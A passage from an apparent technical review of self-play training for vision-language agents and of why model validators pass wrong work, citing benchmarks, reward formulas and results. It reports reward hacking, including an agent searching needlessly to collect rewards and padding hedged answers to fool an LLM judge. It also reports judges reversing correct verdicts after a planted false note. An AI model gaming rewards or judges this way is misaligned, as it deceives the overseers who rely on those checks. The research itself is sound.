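Two versions of the agent exploited their rewards. Without a penalty for needless searches, the agent searched on almost every question to collect the reward for good queries. When a language model judged the answers, the agent wrote longer, hedged replies or offered several answers at once, and the judge sometimes accepted them even though it had the right answer for comparison.

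The agent that judged its own results did better than the one that used GPT-5 as a filter. GPT-5 had the correct answers when it labelled the training data but not when it filtered at run time, which makes this result less surprising. The agent also improved on three benchmarks outside its training data, by 6.5 points on MMSearch, 9.4 on LiveVQA and 0.9 on SimpleVQA.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from knowing when and what to search, and it is less clear that the agent also became better at using the evidence it found. On FVQA and InfoSeek, failures to search when needed fell from 12.6% of wrong answers with the earlier method to 2.7% with the trained agent. The share of wrong answers that came after a search had returned relevant evidence rose from 30.1% to 37.0%. Because the trained agent made fewer errors overall, these errors occurred on roughly 13% of all questions with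 either method. The agent may still have become better at filtering evidence, because it probably had relevant evidence more often and so had more chances to misuse it.

This design needs known answers and a stronger model during training, but neither once the agent is in use. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) avoids the stronger model by starting from images with correct captions. One model alters a caption, judges whether it still fits the image, repairs it using that judgement, and judges the result. The original caption is known to be correct, so training doesn't depend entirely on the model's own judgement. But an altered caption can still be true. If "a man on a bench" becomes "a person on a bench", a Verifier trained to reject every altered caption would learn to reject correct ones.

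## Self-play that generates its own tasks and answers

Agent0-VL and Sherlock learned from questions that people had collected. In self-play, a model also sets the tasks. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it, and reinforcement learning updates one or both. The proposer and solver can be one model given different instructions or two copies of the same model. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to robot research in which the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver failed. On its own, that reward favours impossible tasks, so many later methods reward the proposer for tasks that the solver completes only some of the time.

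Nobody supplies an answer key, so the label (the answer that training treats as correct) must come from another source. How wrong labels arise depends on that source.

### Tasks solved always or never

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose the solver attempts a task eight times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share $p$ of the attempts are right, the advantages are

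$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Proposer's difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, each attempt's reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task. The last column shows $1-|2p-1|$, the proposer's reward in Explorer-Zero, a system for training agents. Other methods drop tasks that the solver gets right zero or eight times.

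The count is the number of attempts that match the label, which may be wrong. If the label is wrong and the solver always gives the right answer, the count is 0 out of 8 and the filter drops the task. But if the solver gives the same wrong answer as the label in three attempts, the count is 3, the task stays, and training reinforces those three wrong answers.

### Majority vote

Chen and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model only a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. The model wrote a problem, then answered it four times. The method treated the most common answer as correct and gave each attempt that matched it a reward of 1. The model also received a reward for writing the problem, which was 1 if some but not all of the answers matched, and 0 if all four matched or all four differed.

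The problems grew harder, from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 by step 20. The solver's published answer to the second problem is 235 instead of about 235.69, because the solver truncated 3.69 to 3. If other attempts made the same error, 235 would become the label. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

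| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 |
| Reward for answer format only | 82.6 | 55.3 |
| Majority vote, proposer not trained | 93.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority vote, both roles trained | 94.8 | 60.0 |

Majority voting clearly helped with multiplication. On linear equations, a reward for formatting alone produced 11 of the 16 points gained. The gain from training the proposer was small compared with the variation between runs. All the trained scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best test results reached at any point during training.

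For programming, the proposer wrote five unit tests along with each problem, and the solver's reward was the share of tests it passed. The solver's success rate on 123 competition problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. The proposer earned its reward whenever the solver passed some but not all of the tests, which was meant to favour moderately difficult problems. However, nothing checked the tests, so this reward can favour faulty ones. If one test has a wrong expected output, a correct program passes four out of five and the proposer is rewarded.

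### A label fixed before the attempt

*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sets each label through its instructions to the proposer, called the Challenger. The Challenger receives an image without a caption and writes a claim that should be true, along with the visual evidence for it. It then changes the claim slightly to make it false. For a chart, "sales peaked in 2019" might become "sales peaked in 2018". The first claim is always labelled "yes" and the second "no". The solver judges each claim three times, describing its evidence before answering yes or no.

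Because the two claims are nearly identical, the solver can't tell them apart by how plausible they sound. This pairing mattered most in the experiments. The model trained with it scored 85.5% on ChartQA. When the Challenger wrote false claims independently instead, the trained model scored 82.7%, below the untrained model's 83.4%.

The solver's published reward is

$$R_S = \pm\,(-\ell),$$

with a plus sign if the answer matches the label and a minus sign if not. Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the words the solver wrote. The researchers describe this as rewarding confident correct answers and penalising confident errors, but the formula does the opposite. At a typical word probability of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.11, while at 0.5 it earns 0.69. Their own proof notes that less certain correct answers earn more. Another appendix describes a reward that rises with probability,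 so the code may differ from the formula.

The Challenger earns the negative of the solver's reward, plus up to 0.2 for keeping the two claims similar. No step checks whether the "true" claim is true or the "false" one false. If the Challenger misreads a chart and labels a false claim "yes", a solver that correctly answers "no" is penalised and the Challenger gains. Wrong labels are thus one of the easiest ways for the Challenger to earn reward. By step 2,000, the solver agreed with about 65% of the labels, but the experiment can't separate the solver's errors from bad labels in the other 35%.

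Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight benchmarks from 64.6 to 66.0, compared with 65.5 for the two best rival methods that used no annotations. Using 1,000 images worked almost as well as using 12,000. In longer runs, the solver drifted towards answering "no" to everything after about 3,000 steps, so the researchers set a minimum reward for correct answers.

PROVE, the method in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, has a more reliable starting point because its images come with captions. An independent audit of a sample found that 90.1% of the captions were fully faithful, 8.2% contained a minor unsupported or ambiguous detail, and 1.7% were materially wrong.

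One model plays three roles. The "Mutator" proposes edits to an image's caption, each changing one object, attribute, count or relation. In one example, the caption described four divers in front of an altar. The Mutator proposed changing "four divers" to "five divers", and software made the edit. The "Verifier" rejected the new caption and explained that the image contained four divers. The "Repairer" received the image, the altered caption and this explanation, but not the original caption, and restored "four". The Verifier then accepted the result.

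The Verifier's two verdicts determine the rewards:

| Role | Earns | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mutator | 1.0 if the Verifier accepts the altered caption; 0.5 if it rejects the repaired one | up to 0.6 for a wide edit |
| Repairer | 0.8 if the Verifier accepts the repair; 0.7 if the verdict changed | up to 0.3 for rewriting |

The Verifier has no reward of its own, but training still changes it because it shares weights with the other roles. None of the reward terms compares the repaired caption with the known original. If a harmless edit leaves the caption true and the Verifier correctly accepts it, the Mutator still receives the full 1.0 reward meant for fooling the Verifier.

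This reward did not lead the Mutator to prefer harmless edits. In an audit using labels from outside the training loop, the share of edits that created a real, local mismatch rose from 82.4% to 92.1%. The share of runs in which the edit, diagnosis, repair and final verdict were all correct rose from 40.8% to 64.2%, so more than a third still contained an error. The trained Verifier also did better on a fixed set of examples, scoring 83.6% compared with 75.8%.

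On four benchmarks of detailed image-caption matching, PROVE raised the average of a model with 2 billion parameters from 83.2 to 86.9. Training on a larger model's judgements reached 86.3 and took less computing time (73 GPU-hours instead of 88), so the main advantage of self-play here is that it needs no larger model. Most of the gain depended on the repair step and the second verdict, without which the average was 84.2. The improvement was narrow. Averaged over three training runs, scores fell by 2 points on ViVerBench, another test of visual verification, and by less than a point on two reasoning benchmarks.

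### An answer computed by a program

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* takes the final calculation away from the model. Its method, VQS, works as follows:

1. A parser, which is a vision-language model, turns an image without a caption into a structured record. For a chart, this lists the categories and values, and for a photograph, the objects, their attributes and how they relate.
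2. A fixed program reads the record, writes a question and computes the answer. The parser then rewrites the question in natural wording.
3. A checker looks at the image and confirms each fact the program used, one at a time.
4. The model tries the question four times without the image. If more than half of its answers are right, the software drops the question.
5. The solver tries it eight times, and the software keeps the question if between one and seven attempts are right.
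6. The solver trains with GRPO, earning 0.9 for an exact match with the computed answer and 0.1 for the right format.

In one case, the parser read 1,334 for China and 340 for the United States from an infographic, and a program subtracted them to get 994. Another wording of the question was how much higher China's number was. The checker read back both numbers, and none of the four guesses made without the image was close to 994.

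The parser also improves without human labels. It describes each image four times, and the checker scores each description by the share of facts it confirms. The parser then trains on the best description if it scores clearly above the average and contains at least four facts.

Human raters compared the labels from this process with those from two common alternatives, a majority vote and a model judge. All three methods labelled the same 500 questions, 125 each for photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics. The majority vote used five answers from the solver, and the model judge chose an answer it accepted from the same five. The last two columns below are counts calculated from the published percentages.

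| Source of the label | Questions kept | Labels right, of those kept | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with checker | 76.0% | 94.4% | 359 | 21 |
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% | 351 | 109 |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% | 373 | 81 |

About 24% of the majority-vote labels and 18% of the judge's labels were wrong, compared with 6% of the program's. The program produced about as many right labels as the other two methods and far fewer wrong ones.

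Some of this advantage comes from VQS being selective. It discarded 24% of the questions, while the majority vote kept any answer that received more than 30% of the votes, so two votes out of five were enough. A stricter vote would have kept fewer questions and probably made fewer mistakes. The questions also came from the program's own templates, which suit it better than open-ended questions would.

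A label can still be wrong if the parser misreads a value, and only the checker can catch that error. But the checker and parser are the same model, and the solver starts from the same weights, although it trains separately. All three may therefore misread an image in the same way. The parser might also omit an object that should be counted, which is hard to catch by confirming only the facts it recorded.

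The researchers tested this by having four other models grade 1,417 of the same facts. The checker rejected 244 of 247 facts that the researchers had deliberately made false, but these may be easier to spot than the parser's own mistakes. Among the facts that the checker accepted, at least two of the other models rejected 26.7% of the arrows in diagrams and 8.3% of the chart values, but none of the claims that an object was present. This suggests that the remaining wrong labels are mostly on arrows and chart values, although disagreement between models doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

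Rewording can also introduce mistakes. With the largest model, four rewritten questions out of 437 swapped the two years being compared, which made the stored yes-or-no answer wrong.

VQS raised the average score across ten benchmarks by 3.2 points for a 2-billion-parameter model, 2.3 points at 4 billion and 2.4 points at 8 billion. The best rival method gained about 1 point or less at each size. Over three rounds with the smallest model, VQS's gain grew from 3.2 to 3.8 points.

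Accurate labels mattered more than the difficulty filter. The smallest model averaged 62.4 with the full method, 62.1 without the difficulty filter and 60.9 without the fact-check. With an untrained parser, 13.2% of the answers were wrong, and the solver's score fell from 59.2 before training to 58.0. Methods based on majority voting still gained slightly, even though the audit found a higher error rate for majority-vote labels. This may be because a wrong majority label is an answer the solver already gives most often, so reinforcing it changes little, while a program's mistake can push the solver towards an answer it would rarely have given.

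### A state reached in an environment

Questions about an image have short answers, but an agent's task may take dozens of steps, each of which changes the environment. The proposer often can't know at the start what is possible. A correct result is a change in stored data or in the position of objects. Self-play on such tasks therefore needs a way to reject bad tasks and a check that software can run after each attempt.

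In one approach, the proposer writes the check. In Self-Challenging, an earlier method, a fixed proposer writes an instruction, a program that tests the result, a sample solution and some examples of failure. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) avoids written tests by having the proposer do the task itself and the software record the resulting state.

In one run in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the proposer found a plate in a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, and declared "Cool a plate" as a subtask. It then returned the plate to the cabinet and submitted the task "Cool a plate and put it in a cabinet". The software recorded the game's state at both points. After a reset, the solver received only the task sentence. It earned a reward of 1 if its final state matched the recorded one, and otherwise a reward equal to the fraction of subtasks whose recorded states it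 had reached.

Doing the task first proves that it is possible. Simple rules then reject proposals that lack a task description, repeat a subtask, or name an app or object that the proposer never encountered. The share of proposals that passed rose from about 45% to 80% during training.

These rules don't check whether the description contains everything needed to reach the recorded state. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps controlled through code, one proposer emptied a shopping cart and added a reminder to the "Inbox" project of a to-do app. Its final task gave the reminder's title and date but not the project. A solver that put the reminder in another project would have followed the instructions, but its final state might not match the recorded one.

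The partial credit can also reward unfinished work. The plate task had only one subtask, so a solver that cooled the plate and then left it on the counter would score 1 out of 1, the same as if it had completed the task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a solver that completes every subtask gets full marks even if it fails the task.

The reward includes partial credit because the solver otherwise learns little from hard tasks. If the solver has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, there is an 85% chance that all 16 attempts in a training group will fail and receive zero reward. It would take 299 attempts per task to bring the chance of identical rewards below 5%. With partial credit, failed attempts that get further earn more, so the solver can learn from them.

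The proposer earns the difficulty reward from the earlier table, based on eight attempts by the solver, plus 0.3 for each distinct subtask and 0.3 for each type of action it uses. In the plate run, the proposer used five types of action and declared one subtask, for a bonus of 1.8, whereas the difficulty reward can't exceed 1. The proposer could therefore earn more from a varied task that the solver always completes than from a less varied one of ideal difficulty.

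The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, according to each benchmark's own tests. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of simple science experiments. The AppWorld results are for a model with 30 billion parameters, and the other results are for one with 4 billion.

| Training | What counts as correct in training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
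| R-Zero | most common final state | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | proposer's written test | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | state the proposer reached | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | benchmark's own tests | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |

Explorer-Zero performed nearly as well as training on human-written tasks in AppWorld, but the gap was larger in ALFWorld. Self-Challenging differs from Explorer-Zero in its source of labels, and it also keeps its proposer fixed and gives no partial credit. A narrower comparison on AppWorld separated some of the effects of these differences. When the proposer wrote tasks without exploring and the most common final state served as the label, the agent completed 29.5% of the test tasks. Having the proposer carry out each task and record the result raised this to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%.

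Self-play also helped when human-written tasks were available. Agents that trained with Explorer-Zero first and then on those tasks reached 98.6% on ALFWorld, 63.3% on ScienceWorld and 69.2% on AppWorld. Some of the improvement may come from their having trained for more steps in total.

The method depends on resetting the environment to exactly the same starting point and comparing its full state afterwards. A simulator allows both, but a live website usually allows neither.

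## Why models approve their own mistakes

There are three explanations for why models pass their own wrong work, and papers often don't distinguish between them. A validator may be lenient, passing too much wrong work whoever produced it. It may favour its own output, right or wrong. Or it may miss an error because it has the same gap in knowledge or perception that caused the error. In some of the self-play systems, for example, one model both produced a label and checked it, so it could misread an image the same way twice.

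To separate the three, researchers can have every model judge every other model's work without knowing which model produced it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Others' wrong work | Own wrong work | Own right work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | passes too much | passes no more than others' | passes no more than others' |
| Self-preference | no prediction | passes more than others' | passes more than others' |
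| Shared blind spot | catches more, unless the other model has the same gap | passes more than others' | may pass more than others' |

Suppose a validator checks an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. It will pass most of its own right answers because it can solve those problems, but it will reject some right answers from other models because it gets those problems wrong. It will therefore seem biased towards its own work even if it isn't. A cleaner test would use only right answers to problems that the validator can also solve.

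### Leniency in judging agents

The evidence for leniency comes mainly from *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which coined the term "agreement bias" for multimodal models' tendency to approve failed runs. It tested validators from more than 13 model families on about 1,300 recorded runs, covering 910 tasks on simulated websites (VisualWebArena) and 369 desktop tasks (OSWorld). The web agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, had completed 47% of its tasks, and the desktop agent, UI-TARS-1.5, had completed 22%.

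Each validator received the task with every screenshot and action, and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". The researchers counted partial success as failure and compared the answers with the results of the benchmarks' own scripts, after fixing errors in the web scripts. On a separate set of runs labelled by people, the fixes raised those scripts' agreement with the labels from 85% to 98%.

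The table gives percentages for six of the validators. The last two columns are for the remedy described below, in which the validator first states what success should look like.

| Validator | Failures detected | Successes passed | Failures detected, expectations first | Successes passed, expectations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34 | 96 | 51 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 96 | 65 | 92 |
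| Llama 4 Maverick | 44 | 92 | 54 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 90 | 78 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 86 | 87 | 85 |

The paper's text gives error detection rates "as low as 50%", but several in its table are lower. Models detected fewer failures when they had to choose between success and failure. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 47% of failures with three options and 36% with only those two.

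The bias did not depend on the validator judging its own work. Andrade and colleagues crossed some of the agents and validators on the web tasks and found these error detection rates:

| Validator | Agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Agent on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Agent on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 63% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28% | – | 42% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash detected failures at a rate 16 points lower in its own runs than in GPT-4o's, more likely because its failures were harder to spot than because it preferred its own work. The Gemini 2.5 agent was the strongest of the three, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had produced neither set of runs, had almost the same gap, 14 points. The validators also never read the agents' written reasoning, so they could not have favoured prose that resembled their own. This comparison can't rule out a blind spot common to both Gemini models,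 and it didn't test GPT-4o as a validator.

Andrade and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which they tested. Training on human ratings may reward agreeable answers over true ones, and a model may have information about what success requires but fail to use it when reviewing a plausible run. In their examples, validators wrote reasons why a flawed run was fine.

A validator can defer to a stated conclusion even after finding evidence against it. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges used tools to check agents' work, but also received a single false note attributed to an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge checked the work, reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note.

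Leniency is weaker in newer models and sometimes absent. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, a model judge disagreed with people on 148 grading decisions. It was too lenient in 79 of them and too strict in 69. GPT-5.4, tested as an alternative judge, mostly erred by rejecting good work.

### Stating expectations first

The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose, Self-Grounded Verification, splits the judgment into two calls to the same model. In the first, the model receives only the task $x$ and the opening screenshot $o_0$, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task. In the second, it receives the full history $h_T$ together with that description $\hat{k}$, and gives its verdict:

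$$\hat{k} = M(x, o_0), \qquad v = M(x, h_T, \hat{k}).$$

In one failed run, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched, put an item in the cart without comparing prices, and stopped before checkout. Ordinary validators marked the run as correct and gave reasons. The two-step validator compared the run with its own description of the task and flagged the missing price comparison.

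Writing the description before seeing the run matters more than the extra text. When Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the run first and wrote the description and the verdict in a single response, it detected 49% of errors on web tasks, barely more than the 47% it detected without any description. In that setup, the model tended to write a description that fitted what the agent had done. Splitting the same instructions into two calls raised the detection rate to 67%, and prompts written for each step raised it to 71%. Replacing the description step with a web search tool did not help (44%).

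On the published averages, the method raised every model's error detection by 8 to 25 points and overall accuracy by 4 to 14. Most validators also rejected successful runs more often, partly because the benchmark's scripts accept shortcuts. For example, an agent that buys the first search result without comparing prices passes if that item happens to be the cheapest, but a validator that checks for a price comparison will reject the run.

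The researchers tested whether better verdicts lead to better work by letting validators intervene while agents were running. In web tasks, the validator sent the agent back if it stopped too early, and in desktop tasks it commented every five steps. In the third setting, a simulated robot arm had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a wrench on it, and the validator could make the arm's control model replan its next movements. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

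| | Web | Desktop | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45 | 22 | 24 |
| With an ordinary validator | 46 | 24 | 16 |
| With expectations stated first | 54 | 27 | 32 |

The web result is the most convincing, since it averages three runs over 910 tasks. The robot column is based on 50 attempts per row, so the difference between the first and last rows is four attempts. Stricter checking did little harm on the web. The stricter validator wrongly rejected finished work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent's revision broke that work on only 0.8%. Runs with the stricter validator used about 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary validator.

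Stating expectations helps when a model knows what to look for and would otherwise not look, but it cannot help much when the model misperceives what it looks at. In one web task, the agent miscounted the items in a picture, and the two-step validator, which ran on the same model, accepted the wrong count.

### Six models judging one another's errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues looked for such cases systematically in *Verification Mirage* (2026). Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, such as which organ is visible or how many lesions there are. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, given the image, the question and the proposed answer.

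On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they approved wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected correct ones. Much of this is leniency, and starting a fresh context did not remove it.

To find out whether models were especially lenient towards themselves, the researchers had all six judge every wrong answer that any of them had given. That made 20,394 wrong answers and 122,364 verdicts, with the source hidden. They fitted a statistical model to the probability that validator $i$ passes a wrong answer from generator $j$. Leaving out the terms for datasets and individual questions, it is

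$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{pass})}{1-\Pr(\text{pass})} = a_i + b_j + c_i\,\mathbf{1}[i=j].$$

Here $a_i$ measures how lenient the validator is in general, and $b_j$ measures how readily any validator accepts the generator's errors. The last term applies only when the validator and generator are the same model, and $e^{c_i}$ is the odds ratio for accepting one's own errors. A ratio of 1 would mean that, other things equal, a model is as likely to accept its own errors as another model's.

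| Validator | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 |

If a validator passes 60% of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it passes about 78% of its own, and 8.53 means about 93%. A validator's general leniency can't explain the difference, because the term $a_i$ already accounts for that leniency. But the matrix contains only wrong answers, so it can't distinguish self-preference from a blind spot for the model's own errors.

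### Preference or blind spot?

Jin and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 1,200 answers, half of them right. If models simply favour their own output, they should pass their own answers more often than other models' answers, by about the same margin whether the answers are right or wrong. The table shows this margin for each validator in percentage points, after adjustment.

| Validator | Wrong answers | Right answers | Difference |
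|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| Lingshu | 18.7 | 4.8 | 13.9 |
| HuatuoGPT | 18.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.0 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| MedGemma | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 |
| Phi-4 | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 |

The difference averages 7.09 points, with a 95% interval of 2.21 to 11.97. Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference cannot fully account for the matrix. The average supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because Gemma-4 contributes most of the difference, and without it the mean falls to 3.3 points. Percentage points are also hard to interpret here, because a validator that already passes nearly every right answer has little room to show a preference among them. HuatuoGPT, for example, passes about 97% of its own right answers. When measured in odds, which allow for this ceiling, HuatuoGPT's difference disappears (odds ratio 0.99), and no single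 model's difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The excess on right answers doesn't establish self-preference either, since a validator that checks answers by solving the question again would also produce it. The analysis adjusted for the validator, generator and dataset, but not for whether the validator could solve the question.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence for blind spots. Researchers had a model retry questions it had answered incorrectly, without showing it the earlier answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. A preference for its own answer can't explain this, because the model couldn't see that answer. In a closer analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt was right only 8.3% of the time. However, the experiment did not compare these results with other models' answers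 to the same questions, so some of the errors may be ones that any model would make.

The evidence for self-preference is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 judges on pairs of texts of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other. It also cites a finding that strong judges prefer their own answers to checkable questions mostly because those answers are right. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether a model is less willing than a fresh one to accept a correct fix to its own draft, and found at most a weak effect on instruction-following tasks whose results can be verified.

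Blind spots don't explain every case. In the robot tests by Bai and colleagues, the model behind Codex recognised most of Codex's false claims when it was given only the final images in a fresh context. Jin and colleagues' models were also much smaller, and medical images may be unusually hard for them. Their false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

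### Errors in olympiad proofs

In mathematics, more capable models can also be tested on each other's solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions, and counted a step as wrong if it was insufficiently justified or relied on an earlier mistake.

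Of the 29 validators tested, the weak ones passed nearly every step, right or wrong. As overall performance fell, the share of wrong steps they caught dropped towards zero, while the share of right steps they passed rose towards 100%.

The three models that wrote the solutions also judged them. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in the other models', which fits both self-preference and a blind spot. But GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been the hardest to find. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three, and its errors were the easiest for every validator to catch, including Claude itself. The difficulty of the errors therefore explains the main pattern. Jin and colleagues estimated what remains after accounting for difficulty, but this study did not.

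There was some sign that models passed their own correct steps more often than another model's. Gemini passed 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. Again, its own approach may simply have been easier for it to follow.

Pandit and colleagues also found that models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they solved correctly, and took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a validator can match the solving accuracy without finding a single error. If 58% of the steps are right, a validator that passes every step is correct 58% of the time.

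### What repeated votes can remove

A common way to make a validator more reliable is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. This works on some errors and not others. If a validator passes a certain wrong candidate with probability $q$ each time, and the votes are independent, a majority of $n$ votes (with $n$ odd) passes it with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}.$$

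As $n$ grows, this goes to 0 if $q$ is below one half and to 1 if it is above.

In an invented example, the validator checks 100 wrong candidates. It always passes 30 of them because it has the same blind spot as the agent. It can detect the errors in the other 70 but misses them 30% of the time. The table shows how many it passes.

| Number of votes | 1 | 3 | 9 | 25 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
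| Passed because of the blind spot | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Passed through random error | 21 | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Total false acceptances | 51 | 45 | 37 | 31 | 30 |

Voting removes almost all the random error but does not correct the blind spot. If the blind spot is only partial, voting can make the results worse. For example, if the validator passed those 30 candidates 80% of the time, a single vote would pass 24 of them and a majority vote of nine would pass about 29. Votes from a second model would remove these errors only where that model did not share the blind spot.

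Leniency also pushes $q$ above one half, so it has the same effect here as a blind spot. When Andrade and colleagues took the majority of eight verdicts per run, error detection went from 47% to 48% on the web tasks and from 63% to 62% on the desktop tasks. On failed web runs, a single verdict was right only 48% of the time, so most verdicts were wrong and voting could not correct them.

Pandit and colleagues got a similar result with gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model. Having the model reason briefly several times and vote on the answer, with up to 16 votes, made no meaningful difference. Letting it reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 on a measure that rewards both catching errors and passing correct steps. Voting only counts the conclusions the model already tends to reach, while longer reasoning can change them.

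Voting may help even less with newer judges. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges were asked to name the step where an agent went wrong. Two GPT-6 judges each gave the same answer in all three passes on most of 20 runs, while GPT-5.5 and the older o3 did so on fewer than half. When a judge gives the same answer each time, right or wrong, there is little random error for voting to average out.

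### Asking a narrower question

If a model tends to give the same answer to the same question, asking it a different question may help. *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that are now old. A model named the object in a given region of a photograph. The researchers then either told it, in the same conversation, to review and refine its answer carefully, or asked it a yes-or-no question about a cropped or marked image of the region, such as "Does this cropped image contain 'wall'?"

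*Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?*, a later version of the study by Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, gives an example with LLaVA-1.5. The model first called a sink a toilet. When it was shown only a crop of the sink, it said the crop contained no toilet. After being told that "toilet" was wrong, it tried "tub", rejected that as well in a new conversation, and then answered "sink".

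The table shows the percentage of regions named correctly in photographs from ADE20k, a set of crowded scenes. The last column uses feedback from the answer key to show what a perfect validator would achieve. GPT-4V had three rounds of yes-or-no or answer-key feedback, and the other models had five. All the models had three rounds of open review.

| Model | First answer | After open review | After yes-or-no checks | After perfect feedback |
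|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 35.9 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| CogVLM | 16.0 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4V | 40.4 | 23.0 | 42.4 | 53.3 |

Every model performed worse with open review, as Huang and colleagues had found for reasoning problems. Asking the narrow question slightly improved every model, including on a second set of photographs. So a model can sometimes detect an error it has just made, without help from another model.

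However, the yes-or-no check simultaneously narrowed the question, hid the earlier conversation and gave a closer, cropped view. The closer view may have mattered most for the open models, which had originally received the region as coordinates in the prompt. Liao and colleagues did not report how well these models name objects when given the crops from the start.

Jin and colleagues tested the closer view separately and found no clear benefit. They marked or cropped the relevant region in 194 medical cases and still asked the validators whether the proposed answer was correct. Marking reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4, so the validators became stricter but no better at telling the two apart. Cropping reduced the acceptance of right answers more than that of wrong ones. The intervals are wide, but the results suggest that a better view is not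 enough if the model still has to solve the same hard problem.

A narrower question can make it easier for a model to catch its mistake. If it has mistaken a sink for a toilet, it can be asked whether a crop of the image contains a toilet. It can answer without coming up with the word "sink", and it isn't continuing a conversation in which it has already committed to "toilet". But this works only if the question depends on something the model can perceive and the model bases its verdict on what it perceives.

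Another of Jin and colleagues' experiments illustrates the first condition. Models judged whether the centre of a marked box lay left or right of an image's midpoint, or above or below it. They were right in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given a true coordinate for the wrong axis. Even 57% is poor when the prompt contains the deciding fact, so the models were also bad at acting on evidence.

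The researchers built a method, MirageCheck, to meet both conditions. It rechecks only answers that the validator has already passed:

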